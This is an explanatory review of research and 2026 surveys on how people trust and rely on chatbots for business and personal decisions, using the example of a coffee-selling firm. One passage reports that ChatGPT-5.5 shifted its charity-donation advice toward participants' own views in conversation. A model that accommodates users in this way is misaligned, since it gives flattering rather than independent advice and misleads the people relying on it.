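# Public Trust in Chatbots as Collaborators in Decisions and Process Automation

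## What it means to trust and rely on a chatbot

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that learns from very large amounts of text and produces language in reply to a request. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product through which people converse with an LLM. People use chatbots to draft and summarise text, and to help with decisions such as what to charge for a product, where to advertise and what to do with savings. How useful that help is depends on the quality of the advice and on how people respond to it. Researchers usually study people's responses under the name of trust, a word that covers several different things.

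A chatbot can help at almost any point in a decision. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) uses Herbert Simon's three phases of decision-making: recognising a problem and gathering information about it, working out the options and the criteria, and choosing. An LLM can turn a vague worry into a clearer question in the first phase, propose alternatives in the second, and compare them against the criteria in the third.

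Suppose the owner of a small firm that sells coffee beans online is deciding how to price a new subscription, how to split the monthly advertising budget between search engines and social media, and what to do with £40,000 of spare cash. She could give a chatbot any of four roles in this work.

| Role | What the chatbot does | What the owner does | What relying on it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Turns her notes on competitors' prices into a table | Reads the table and sets the price | Using the table without checking it against the notes |
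| Adviser | Recommends a price and gives reasons | Accepts, changes or rejects the price | Following the recommendation |
| Teammate | Works on the budget over several sessions, proposing and revising | Does part of the work and settles disagreements | Building on its contributions |
| Delegate | Moves advertising money between channels itself | Sets limits and looks at the results | Letting it act |

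A delegate in this sense is what the industry calls an agent, an LLM with tools and permission to carry out steps itself. The roles overlap, and a chatbot can play three of them in one conversation. The line between adviser and delegate is especially easy to cross. Eigner and Händler describe an arrangement in which the AI makes suggestions and the person stays responsible for the final decision. But Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that when a system offers a single answer and the person can only accept or dismiss it, the AI has in effect made the choice.

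Benk and Sokol go further and treat acting on AI advice as itself a form of delegation, one of several ways to cope with not knowing what to do. The owner could instead adopt a rule, such as matching the largest competitor's price, or take a small step, such as trying a higher price for a month. She may sensibly choose another strategy over trusting the chatbot, even if the chatbot is good.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

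The most widely used definition of trust in organisational research concerns trust between people and comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so a business owner needs trust when she asks a chatbot where to put £40,000, but not when she asks it for a pun on "espresso".

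Mayer and colleagues argue that people judge another party on three qualities:

- **Ability** is skill within a particular domain.
- **Benevolence** is the wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately. A kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works may damage a junior colleague's career, and a brilliant mentor who doesn't care about the colleague may not be safe to confide in. Because ability is specific to a domain, Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" must be followed by "trust them to do what?" A chatbot's skill at writing advertising copy is weak evidence that it understands bond yields. People also differ in their general readiness to trust, which matters most before they know anything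 about the other party.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) extends the idea to machines such as autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers. It defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where an "agent" can be a person or a machine. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Mayer and colleagues' "willingness" is a little closer to action than Lee and See's "attitude", but both works distinguish trust from the behaviour it can lead to.

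Trust is the attitude of expecting a chatbot to help in a situation where the person could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of following the chatbot's advice or letting it act. Trustworthiness is a property of the chatbot, the degree to which it deserves trust for a given task.

Perceived risk helps explain why the same level of trust can lead to different behaviour. Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare their trust with the risk they see in the situation, and act only if the trust is greater. Without changing her opinion of the chatbot, the owner might let its advice guide how she spends £200 on advertising but not how she uses the cash reserve.

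A chatbot's trustworthiness can also be difficult to establish. Benk and Sokol describe trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness is what causes it. An owner who trusts the chatbot because its last six sales forecasts were close has warranted trust in its forecasting. An owner who trusts it because it writes confident paragraphs may feel the same way, but for a reason that has little to do with the forecasts. Applying this test requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. The firm can check a forecast of subscriber numbers at the end of the month, but it cannot check a pricing strategy the same way, because it never sees what would have happened at a different price. Its aims may also change during the conversation, for example from quick growth to a steady margin. Benk and Sokol call such ill-defined problems "large-world" problems and argue that researchers too often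 study them as if they had known correct answers.

### How trust and reliance come apart

Suppose the firm's marketing assistant thinks the chatbot's weekly budget splits are poor. The owner requires him to use them, and he has no time to work out alternatives, so he enters them every Monday. Anyone looking at the advertising account would see complete reliance. Mayer and colleagues observe that people who do not trust each other may still cooperate because of controls or a lack of alternatives. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same point about AI in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, noting that people may have to rely on a system they have little trust in.

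The firm's bookkeeper, by contrast, trusts the chatbot but doesn't rely on it. She thinks it would produce a good cash-flow forecast, but her accounting software already makes one, so she never asks for it. Mayer and colleagues allow for this too, since a person takes a risk only when acting on trust. Lee and See add that an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

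People's trust in a system and their reliance on it may not match how trustworthy it is. Lee and See recount how operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. They also describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on an automated navigation system after it malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

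An experiment with ChatGPT-5.5 found high stated trust (trust reported in a questionnaire) but no matching difference in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with the chatbot or another participant, while others received no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and found its advice more convincing. Average donations were £25.8 after a chat with the chatbot, £28.3 after a chat with a person and £30.4 without advice, differences small enough to be due to chance.

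This does not prove that participants ignored the chatbot. When advisers named a sum, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.7 and the humans' £35.9, so extra trust in the chatbot was unlikely to lead to a different donation. The experiment does show that behaviour cannot be inferred directly from a trust score.

### Whether benevolence and integrity apply to software

Ability carries over to software without much trouble. Benevolence and integrity are harder, because they concern what somebody wants and which principles they hold.

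One view is that definitions of trust between people do not apply to chatbots. Mayer and colleagues reserve their definition for a party whom the trusting person perceives "to act and react with volition". They write that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to trust. By the same reasoning, someone who follows a chatbot's advice takes a risk on its accuracy but does not trust it. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions and so lacks the qualities most central to trust between people, such as loyalty and goodwill.

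They also describe an experiment which suggests that people sense the difference. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump both times. Participants' willingness to hand over to the "operator" depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to others, but their willingness to hand over to the machine did not. On this view, people don't worry about what a machine thinks of them, so they have only its performance to judge. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) accordingly emphasises reliability, accuracy and transparency.

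The other answer starts from the software's designers, who had a purpose in building it. Lee and See therefore translate the three human qualities into three kinds of information about a machine. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the system does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why its designers built it and whether the present use fits that intention. The coffee firm's owner can reasonably ask about purpose without supposing that the software has feelings. She can ask whether the chatbot's developer earns anything when she spends more on search advertising, and whether the developer trained the model to give good advice or to keep customers coming back.

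Lee and See observed in 2004 that people may attribute motives to automation as it takes on human characteristics such as speech, and chatbots now have many such characteristics. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions and found that perceived warmth, competence and cognitive empathy (roughly, seeming to understand what the other person has in mind) predicted trust in the model. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* stresses reliability, but also holds that the conversational abilities of LLMs trigger the kind of trust that people extend to one another.

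Mayer and colleagues' wording allows for this, since it requires only that the trusting person *perceive* volition. An owner who feels that the chatbot is on her side trusts it in their sense, even if she is mistaken about its nature. So the two answers conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot's apparent goodwill is poor evidence that its advice is sound, and the owner would do better to look at its record and its developer's interests. But a researcher explaining why she trusts it must take the apparent goodwill into account.

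### The judge-adviser experiment

Questionnaires can record trust, but to observe reliance, researchers often use the judge-adviser experiment. The participant, called the "judge", answers a question alone, sees advice from a person or a machine, and then answers again, sometimes with a payment for accuracy. Researchers compare the two answers to see how far the judge moved.

When a question offers a choice between options, the usual measure is the switch rate, which is the share of people who change to the advised answer among those whose first answer differed from it. Suppose 40 shop owners are choosing between a flat subscription price and a tiered one, and the chatbot recommends tiers to all of them. Ten had already picked tiers. Of the other 30, 12 switch to tiers, so the switch rate is 40%. In the end, 22 of the 40 (55%) agree with the chatbot, but that figure overstates its influence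 because it includes the ten who had already picked tiers. Raees and Papangelis add that agreement and switching do not by themselves show good reliance, since the advice may be wrong.

For numerical answers researchers use the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)**

Suppose the owner expects 100 subscribers in the first month, the chatbot forecasts 160, and she settles on 130. She has moved 30 of the 60 subscribers between her estimate and the chatbot's, so the weight is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had adopted 160. It can also be negative. A final answer of 88 gives −0.2, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of advice in computational pathology, would interpret as a reaction against the advice, perhaps out of distrust.

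The measure works poorly when the chatbot's advice is equal or close to the owner's first estimate. If the chatbot had also said 100, the formula would divide by zero and give no value, though the owner might well have become more confident. If it had said 102 and the owner's final answer were 104, the weight would be 2, even though the answer hardly changed.

The average weight people give to advice can also hide differences between them. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or from one in which half adopt it fully and half ignore it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-adviser studies, distinguishing between declining advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response, and full adoption was fairly rare. The mix varied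 a good deal between studies, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

The standard procedure also gives the judge the advice, whereas in ordinary life people have to seek it out. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) ran a forecasting game with 69 participants and labelled the advice as coming from an enterprise AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When participants saw advice from both AI sources, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first estimate. In rounds where getting the personal assistant's advice took an extra step, some never asked for it, and others tried but failed to get it. The sample is small, but it illustrates that low reliance may mean either that people discount a chatbot's advice or that they never open the chatbot.

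### Why a high weight is not in itself a fault

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested the advice would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. The datasets predate ChatGPT, so they offer a baseline for advice-taking in general, not a measurement of how people treat chatbots.

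Most of these figures are probably too low. The tendency to favour one's own estimate is called egocentric discounting, and one explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for the adviser's. It reduces accuracy, as the subscription example shows. If 140 people subscribe, the owner's estimate of 100 was 40 too low and the chatbot's 160 was 20 too high, but the average of 130 is only 10 too low because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. When two independent estimates are of similar quality, it is therefore sensible to give the advice a weight of about 0.5.

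When the adviser is better than the judge, the sensible weight is higher still. Liu and Sinchaisri model this with a ratio, *r*, which is the variance of the judge's own uncertainty divided by the variance of the error she expects in the advice. A large *r* means she thinks the advice is much more precise than her own guess. Her best estimate gives the advice a weight of *r* ÷ (1 + *r*). This weight is 0.5 when *r* = 1 and rises to 0.8 when *r* = 4, in which case the owner would settle on 148 subscribers.

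But *r* describes what the judge believes. If the chatbot's forecasts really are that much more precise, the right weight is 0.8, and an owner who gives them only 0.3 loses accuracy. If her own guesses are more precise by the same factor, the right weight is 0.2. Her behaviour would look identical in both cases. Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, so a researcher can't identify it without knowing how good the advice was.

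Independence matters too, and chatbots can undermine it. An owner who types "I'm expecting about 100 subscribers, does that sound right?" reveals her estimate before getting a second one. Maier and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5.5 gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts when asked directly about the lottery decision, but its suggestions in live chats with participants averaged the £36.7 mentioned above. They conclude that the model came to resemble the participants by accommodating their point of view. Advice that has shifted towards the user's view adds less information than a separate opinion would, so averaging the two corrects fewer errors.

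### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chatbots, researchers asked whether people underuse or favour advice from statistical algorithms, which typically gave a forecast without any conversation. Two well-known papers seem to have opposite findings.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to tie their pay to the forecasts of either an algorithm or a human. Participants who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same error.

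Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The experiments covered a visual estimate, the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another adviser's. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

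The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are more compatible than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues note in a footnote that the 2015 paper was about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, but that later writers have cited it as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general. Preferences also depend on what people know about performance. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-examined data behind the claim that patients always prefer a human to a medical AI. They found that patients preferred the human when the two had equal track records, but chose the AI when they knew it had performed better.

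## What surveys and online discussion show about public trust

In a judge-adviser experiment, researchers observe how people use advice. Surveys and online posts cover far more people, but they show only how much people say they trust chatbots, and the answers depend heavily on who replies and what they are asked.

### Use of AI at work

US employees' use of AI at work has grown steadily. Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. The figures were 50%, 28% and 13% in February 2026, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and 45%, 23% and 10% in August 2025, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Both earlier rounds of the survey had more than 23,000 respondents, so changes of a few points are unlikely to be noise.

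These figures measure use, and people can use a chatbot without trusting it much. Gallup also found in May 2026 that 65% of employees in organisations with AI thought it had helped their productivity. An employee could say this because a chatbot saves her an hour of drafting a day, and still ignore its opinion on pricing.

According to Gallup, nearly half of US employees never use AI at work or use it less than a few times a year, so surveys that cover only AI users leave out a large group who may be less trusting.

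### Trusting AI over one's own judgement

In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, ran a widely reported survey of 5,002 US office workers who used AI at work and whose employers had at least 100 staff. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives trusted AI more than their own judgement, as did 34.8% of the 1,547 managers and 16.3% of the 2,952 workers who managed nobody. The executive group included vice-presidents, owners and founders.

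The headlines were about executives, but managers gave almost the same answer. The two-point difference between them could easily be chance in a sample this size. Both groups differed from other staff by far too much for chance to explain, so the divide seems to be between people who manage others and people who don't. Most people at every level did not put AI above their own judgement, though about 24% of the whole sample did.

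International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026) reports that executives were more than twice as likely as workers to favour AI over advice from a knowledgeable colleague, and 2.5 times as likely to trust what AI produces.

*Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that about 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. But Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, said executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubt.

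Both findings can be true, because executives can rely on AI without trusting it. An executive might check an AI market estimate, remain unsure of it, and still put it in a presentation because she is short of time. The figure of 3.3 is hard to judge without the two percentages behind it, since 10% against 3% gives about the same ratio as 66% against 20%. The 81% is based on executives' own reports of their diligence, which nobody checked against their work.

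Elliott offers several explanations for the gap between leaders and their staff. Leaders mostly need summaries and high-level answers, which AI does well, while their staff deal with specifics, where its weaknesses show. Leaders are also under pressure to have answers quickly. Finally, they have less reason to fear losing their jobs over a mistake, and he thinks this is almost certainly why they use outputs they doubt.

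If AI performs better on the tasks that executives give it, some of their extra trust is warranted. But executives may also see fewer of its errors. Elliott told Peck about technology executives who build a prototype with AI over a weekend and then expect their teams to turn it quickly into a working product. The team then finds problems with the prototype that the executive may not see. A survey of attitudes can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't measure how good the AI's answers were.

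Feelings about AI in general may also affect the answers. In the same survey, 85% of executives were at least somewhat optimistic about what AI would do for their organisation, compared with 56% of employees. 41% of employees were pessimistic about its effect on society, compared with 17% of executives. Charter's researchers interviewed another 91 workers and found that as people became better at using AI, they became more aware of how much of their work could be done without them. That awareness gives workers a reason to answer less favourably that has little to do with AI's accuracy.

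People may not be candid about AI. International Business Times reports that 36% of the AI users in the survey had hidden their use from a manager, colleague or client, most often because they feared seeming incompetent. Some may have been just as reluctant to tell a researcher that they trust AI over themselves.

### Surveys that seem to disagree

Another survey from the same summer seems to contradict Charter's. In June 2026 Resume Now, a company with an AI tool for writing CVs, surveyed 1,006 employed US adults. Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) reports that 97% of them rely on human judgement before turning to AI when making decisions at work, while 3% go to AI first.

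The 97% combines the 74% of workers who start with their own judgement and the 23% who start by asking coworkers or managers. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes the choice as one between these human sources and "AI tools or automated systems". The question is therefore about which source people consult first. The owner of the coffee firm might think about a subscription price for a minute, ask a chatbot, and then adopt its suggestion in full. She would count among the 97%, but she might also tell Charter that she trusts AI more than her own judgement.

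Resume Now also asked workers whom they would follow if AI and a coworker disagreed, and 72% chose the coworker while 28% chose the AI. This question is about trust, and the responses are much closer to Charter's figures than the 97% is. Of all the workers in the sample, 28% had not been using AI at work a year before.

For decisions that were both urgent and important, 60% of workers said they would rely on their own judgement, 33% on colleagues and 7% on AI. Compared with decisions in general, fewer chose their own judgement, while more chose colleagues and slightly more chose AI. Human Resources Director writes that the preference for human judgement grows stronger under pressure, but these figures suggest that it weakens slightly.

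A third survey, on whom people consult, had a different result again. YouGov polled 1,068 Australian employees between January and June 2026 for ELMO, which sells software to human resources departments. Human Resources Director's *AI is starting to outrank managers as workers' first stop for advice* (2026) reports that one in seven would ask AI before a manager or colleague, 42% would go to a person first, and 44% said it depended on the task. Among senior leaders and business owners, 26% would ask AI first, so the difference between ranks appears in Australia too.

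| Survey | Who answered | Question | Share choosing AI | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, August 2026 | 5,002 US office workers who use AI | Do you trust AI more than your own judgement? | 32.8% of executives, 34.8% of managers, 16.3% of other staff | Workplace research and media company |
| Resume Now, June 2026 | 1,006 employed US adults | What do you turn to first in a decision? | 3% | Maker of an AI CV tool |
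| Resume Now, June 2026 | The same 1,006 adults | Whom would you follow if AI and a coworker disagreed? | 28% | Maker of an AI CV tool |
| ELMO, January to June 2026 | 1,068 Australian employees | Do you ask AI or a person first for advice? | About 14% overall, 26% of senior leaders and owners | Maker of HR software |

*The questions are paraphrases.*

Much of the difference between the 3% and the 14% probably comes from the options each survey offered. Resume Now let people say that they start with their own judgement, and about three-quarters did. ELMO asked only about seeking advice from somebody or something else. Of the 26% in Resume Now's survey who start elsewhere, about 12% chose AI (3 of the 26 percentage points), which is close to ELMO's 14%.

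People sometimes go to AI first for reasons other than trust. The Australian employees' most common reason for preferring it was speed (57%), ahead of convenience and better answers (44% each). An employee may ask a chatbot first because it replies at once, and then take the answer to a manager.

Batchelder cites 2025 research by the software company SAP in which 74% of executives trusted AI more than colleagues or friends for business advice, more than twice the share of Charter's executives who trusted it over themselves. Executives may trust their own judgement more than their colleagues', but SAP also sells AI to businesses, and the two samples may have differed. Batchelder also describes a Gallup survey of Americans aged 14 to 29, in which 69% of those with jobs trusted work done without AI more than AI-assisted work. The question was about finished work, and half of the age group still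 used generative AI every week.

Sponsors may affect results without being dishonest, by choosing which questions to ask and which figure to headline. Companies selling training or oversight benefit from worrying results, while those selling AI benefit from results that show confidence. In these surveys, wording explains so much of the disagreement that bias isn't needed to explain the rest. The most consistent finding is the difference between ranks, which Charter and ELMO both found using different questions in different countries.

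### Trust among the general public

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 about information on six topics. For two randomly chosen topics, each person rated how much they trusted the accuracy of information they would get from chatbots, experts, online search, friends and family, news media and social media.

Most people trusted chatbots at least somewhat on five of the six topics: public services (71%), climate change (70%), legal matters (69%), health (67%) and elections (63%). Only 38% trusted them on personal relationships. Much of this trust was moderate. On health, for example, 18% trusted chatbots "very much", and the rest of the 67% chose "somewhat".

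Chatbots ranked in the middle for trust. For health information, 97% of respondents trusted experts at least somewhat, compared with 82% for online search, 80% for friends and family, 67% for chatbots, 42% for newspapers and television, and 19% for social media. The order was similar on other topics, although chatbots ranked above friends and family on climate change.

So a majority can trust chatbots while preferring several other sources. But people don't always use the source they trust most. Enock and Margetts point out that someone may choose a source they trust enough and can reach easily over a better one that is harder to reach. For example, almost everyone trusts solicitors on legal matters, but solicitors charge for answers and may take a week to give them.

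Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. The odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high for people who used them at least weekly as for everyone else, depending on the topic. Odds are the number of people who trust divided by the number who don't, so quadrupling the odds would raise the share who trust from 40% to about 73%. Age mattered much less, and older people were, unexpectedly, slightly more likely to trust chatbots on elections, law and health.

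Chatbot users may be more trusting because they find the answers useful, or they may have started using chatbots because they already trusted them. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an online platform whose members sign up to take part in research. They matched the sample to the UK population on age, sex and region, but 93% of it had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 survey by Ipsos for the BBC. Since users are more trusting, whatever the reason, the results probably overstate how many people in the UK trust chatbots.

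The survey also found that 77% of people felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% must have felt both. Asking about only one of these feelings would give a lopsided picture of public opinion.

A study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, published in 2025, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. The study covered AI systems in general and took place before the current chatbots existed.

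None of these population figures covers letting AI act alone, which people seem to regard differently. SalesTechStar's *Only 17% Say Workplace AI Is Reliable Without Human Oversight* reports a company's survey in which only 17% of people who use AI at work thought it could run with minimal human involvement.

### Trust and distrust on Reddit

People on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, choose their own topics instead of answering a survey's questions. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, studied 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 of these forums, written between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2025. They classed 31% of the posts as expressing trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and 41% neither.

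There were too many posts to label by hand, so the Drexel University researchers had people label a sample and a model label the rest. They recruited annotators through Prolific and had five of them read each of 2,690 posts. The annotators decided whether the post expressed trust, distrust, both or neither, and noted who seemed to be writing and the grounds for any trust or distrust. The researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three annotators agreed.

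The annotators agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All five agreed on only a quarter of the posts that the researchers kept, so people often disagree about whether a post expresses trust at all.

The researchers next tested a range of language models on 446 posts that people had already labelled. GPT-5.1 did best, so they used it to label the full collection. It found 91% of the posts that people had labelled as distrust and 80% of those labelled as trust, but only 15% of those labelled as both. When it labelled a post "neither", it was right only 55% of the time, and "neither" was the largest group in the full collection.

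Distrust was more common than trust in the posts that people labelled (979 to 812), but trust was more common in the full collection, which the model labelled (about 71,000 to 61,000). The model's known errors don't explain the reversal, because on the test posts it slightly undercounted trust and overcounted distrust. The smaller sample may have contained a different mix of posts, or the model may have behaved differently on posts unlike those in the test. Trust's small lead is therefore not very reliable, and it is safer to conclude that both attitudes were common throughout the period and neither dominated.

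The study may also be measuring satisfaction as much as trust. One post that the annotators counted as trust came from a student who used ChatGPT to make a physics revision sheet and found it much easier to learn that way. In a post counted as distrust, the writer complained that GPT-4 had become slow and kept failing with an error. Neither post shows whether the writer would follow the chatbot's advice when something important depended on it.

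#### What people gave as their reasons

Personal experience was the most common reason for both trust and distrust, far ahead of media reports, expert opinion or friends' views. People who expressed trust usually cited competence. The model gave that label to about 71,000 posts, around 95% of those expressing any trust, and labeled about 8,500 as citing integrity. Distrust was also mostly about unreliable or incompetent answers, though about 10,000 posts suggested that AI meant harm.

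People on Reddit talk about a chatbot's ability far more than its benevolence or integrity, to use Mayer and colleagues' terms. That doesn't prove that benevolence and integrity have little effect on trust. Both the models and the human annotators had trouble recognising integrity and transparency. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* adds that social media may encourage people to write about whether something worked but not about their ethical views. A person may also respond to a chatbot's warmth without mentioning or noticing it.

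Trust outweighed distrust among business leaders, academics, software developers and technology professionals, but the reverse was true among AI ethicists and the general public. The result for business leaders agrees with Charter's, which came from a quite different kind of evidence. However, GPT-5.1 inferred each writer's role from the post, so some of the Reddit users it labeled as business leaders may not be business leaders.

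#### What Reddit cannot show

People who post in forums about AI are not a representative sample of the public. Pessianzadeh and colleagues note that Reddit users tend to be younger and more interested in technology, and that their study covered only posts in English. The 31% and 26% are also shares of posts, not people, so someone who complains every week is counted many times and a satisfied user who never posts isn't counted at all. People are more likely to post when a chatbot has delighted or infuriated them than when it has done an adequate job.

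The collection also ends in June 2025, and people who wrote about GPT-4's failures were judging a much weaker system than those available at the end of 2026. If trust comes mainly from personal experience, attitudes may have changed since then as the models improved.

### Evidence that arrives late

Before trying a system, people may rely on what others write about it, especially with agents, which are newer than chatbots. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, studied how soon someone in an online discussion asks for evidence or supplies it.

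Researchers collected 865 threads from January and early February 2026 from two Reddit forums about agents, r/moltbook and r/openclaw. r/moltbook is mostly for speculation and personal stories, and r/openclaw is mostly for practical matters such as installing and repairing software. A computer program searched the comments for signs of checking, such as the words "source" and "proof", a web link or the phrase "I checked". The researchers then compared the highest-scoring quarter of threads (scores are roughly upvotes minus downvotes) with the rest.

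| | r/moltbook, popular threads | r/moltbook, other threads | r/openclaw, popular threads | r/openclaw, other threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads with any sign of checking | 33% | 16% | 54% | 35% |
| Median wait for the first sign, where there was one | 4.2 hours | 0.3 hours | 0 hours | 0 hours |

Popular threads were more likely to contain checking, but on r/moltbook it came later than in other threads. Among r/moltbook threads with checking, it appeared within an hour in 27% of popular threads and 72% of the others. On r/openclaw, checking typically appeared immediately in threads that had any, though in a minority of popular threads it took several hours.

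Shi and DiFranzo suggest that readers assume somebody else has already checked a popular thread, so early claims become widely believed before any evidence arrives. Their abstract describes checking in popular threads as "significantly delayed or entirely absent". This overstates their results, because checking was absent less often from popular threads than from others.

Another, simpler explanation for the delay is that popular threads stay active longer and attract more comments, so they have more chances to receive a late request for evidence. If a thread goes quiet after twenty minutes, any request for evidence has to come before then. This difference alone could produce both more checking and later checking in popular threads.

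The threads were also small, averaging about two comments each, and a score of 6 was enough to count as popular on r/moltbook. The researchers recorded scores at the end of the study, so early readers of a thread would not necessarily have seen that it was popular. The study still establishes that most threads in three of the four groups contained no explicit checking. Someone who forms an opinion of agents from such discussions is often reading claims that nobody has publicly questioned or supported.

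### What stated trust is worth

Peck notes that Charter measured what executives say about trusting AI, not whether they follow it in important decisions. Stated trust can differ from behavior, as it did in Maier and colleagues' charity experiment.

A more direct test is to measure trust and reliance in the same people. Researchers did this in 2026 when they validated TAIGHA, a questionnaire about trust in AI-generated health advice. TAIGHA scores correlated with reliance at 0.35, compared with 0.24 for an older questionnaire about trust in general.

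A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing someone's trust score would be no help in predicting how much they rely on advice, and at 1 it would allow a perfect prediction. For values in between, the best straight-line prediction is:

**predicted reliance = correlation × trust score**

For someone whose trust is one standard deviation above average (higher than about 84% of people, if scores follow a bell curve), TAIGHA's figure predicts reliance 0.35 standard deviations above average, while the general questionnaire's figure predicts 0.24.

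Trust scores only weakly predict how much any one person will rely on a chatbot. Based on the squared correlations, trust accounts for 12% of the variation in reliance when measured with TAIGHA and 6% when measured with the general scale. The rest reflects other things, such as how sure people were of their own answer, how much was at stake, and luck. Predictions based on the TAIGHA score would have errors only about 6% smaller than predicting average reliance for everybody.

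Suppose the coffee firm's owner and her bookkeeper both fill in the questionnaire, and the owner scores as more trusting. If the scores follow the usual bell curves, the chance that she also relies more on the advice is about 61% with a correlation of 0.35 and 58% with 0.24, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Stated trust is more useful for comparing large groups, where individual differences average out. As a rough example, if trust in AI follows a bell curve in each group, Charter's shares of 32.8% for executives and 16.3% for workers mean that the average executive is about half a standard deviation more trusting than the average worker. Multiplying by 0.35 gives a difference in reliance of about 0.19 standard deviations. If 50 out of 100 workers would follow a piece of AI advice, we would then expect about 57 out of 100 executives to follow it, which is a noticeable but modest difference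 given that executives are twice as likely to say they trust AI.

That calculation applies a correlation from health advice to office work, and it assumes that trust and reliance are related across ranks as they are across individuals. It also treats a single survey question as equivalent to a purpose-built questionnaire, though the single question is probably a less accurate measure. The true difference could be larger or smaller. For example, executives have more freedom than their staff to act on AI advice, and they may use it for different decisions.

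The low correlations may understate the influence of trust on behaviour. If researchers observe only one or two decisions per person, chance strongly affects how reliant each person appears, which lowers the correlation. Trust might also matter more over a year of daily use than in one sitting. But a correlation could also overstate its influence if something else raises both trust and reliance. For example, a person who knows little about medicine might trust the chatbot more and follow its advice more because she has no answer of her own.

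The more specific questionnaire had the higher correlation, which is expected if trust depends on the task. A business that wants to know whether its staff will follow a chatbot's budget recommendations would learn more by asking about those recommendations than about AI in general, and more still by checking how often staff change the recommendations before using them.

Even a perfect correlation would leave out the quality of the advice.

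## Perceived intelligence and perceived warmth

Reddit users who expressed trust in generative AI usually cited its competence. This was their impression, and a chatbot can seem more or less competent than it is. Researchers call this impression perceived intelligence, meaning how much a person believes a system can know, reason and plan. People also form an impression of a chatbot's warmth, or how friendly and well-meaning it seems. Both impressions may affect whether they take its advice.

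### How researchers measure perceived intelligence

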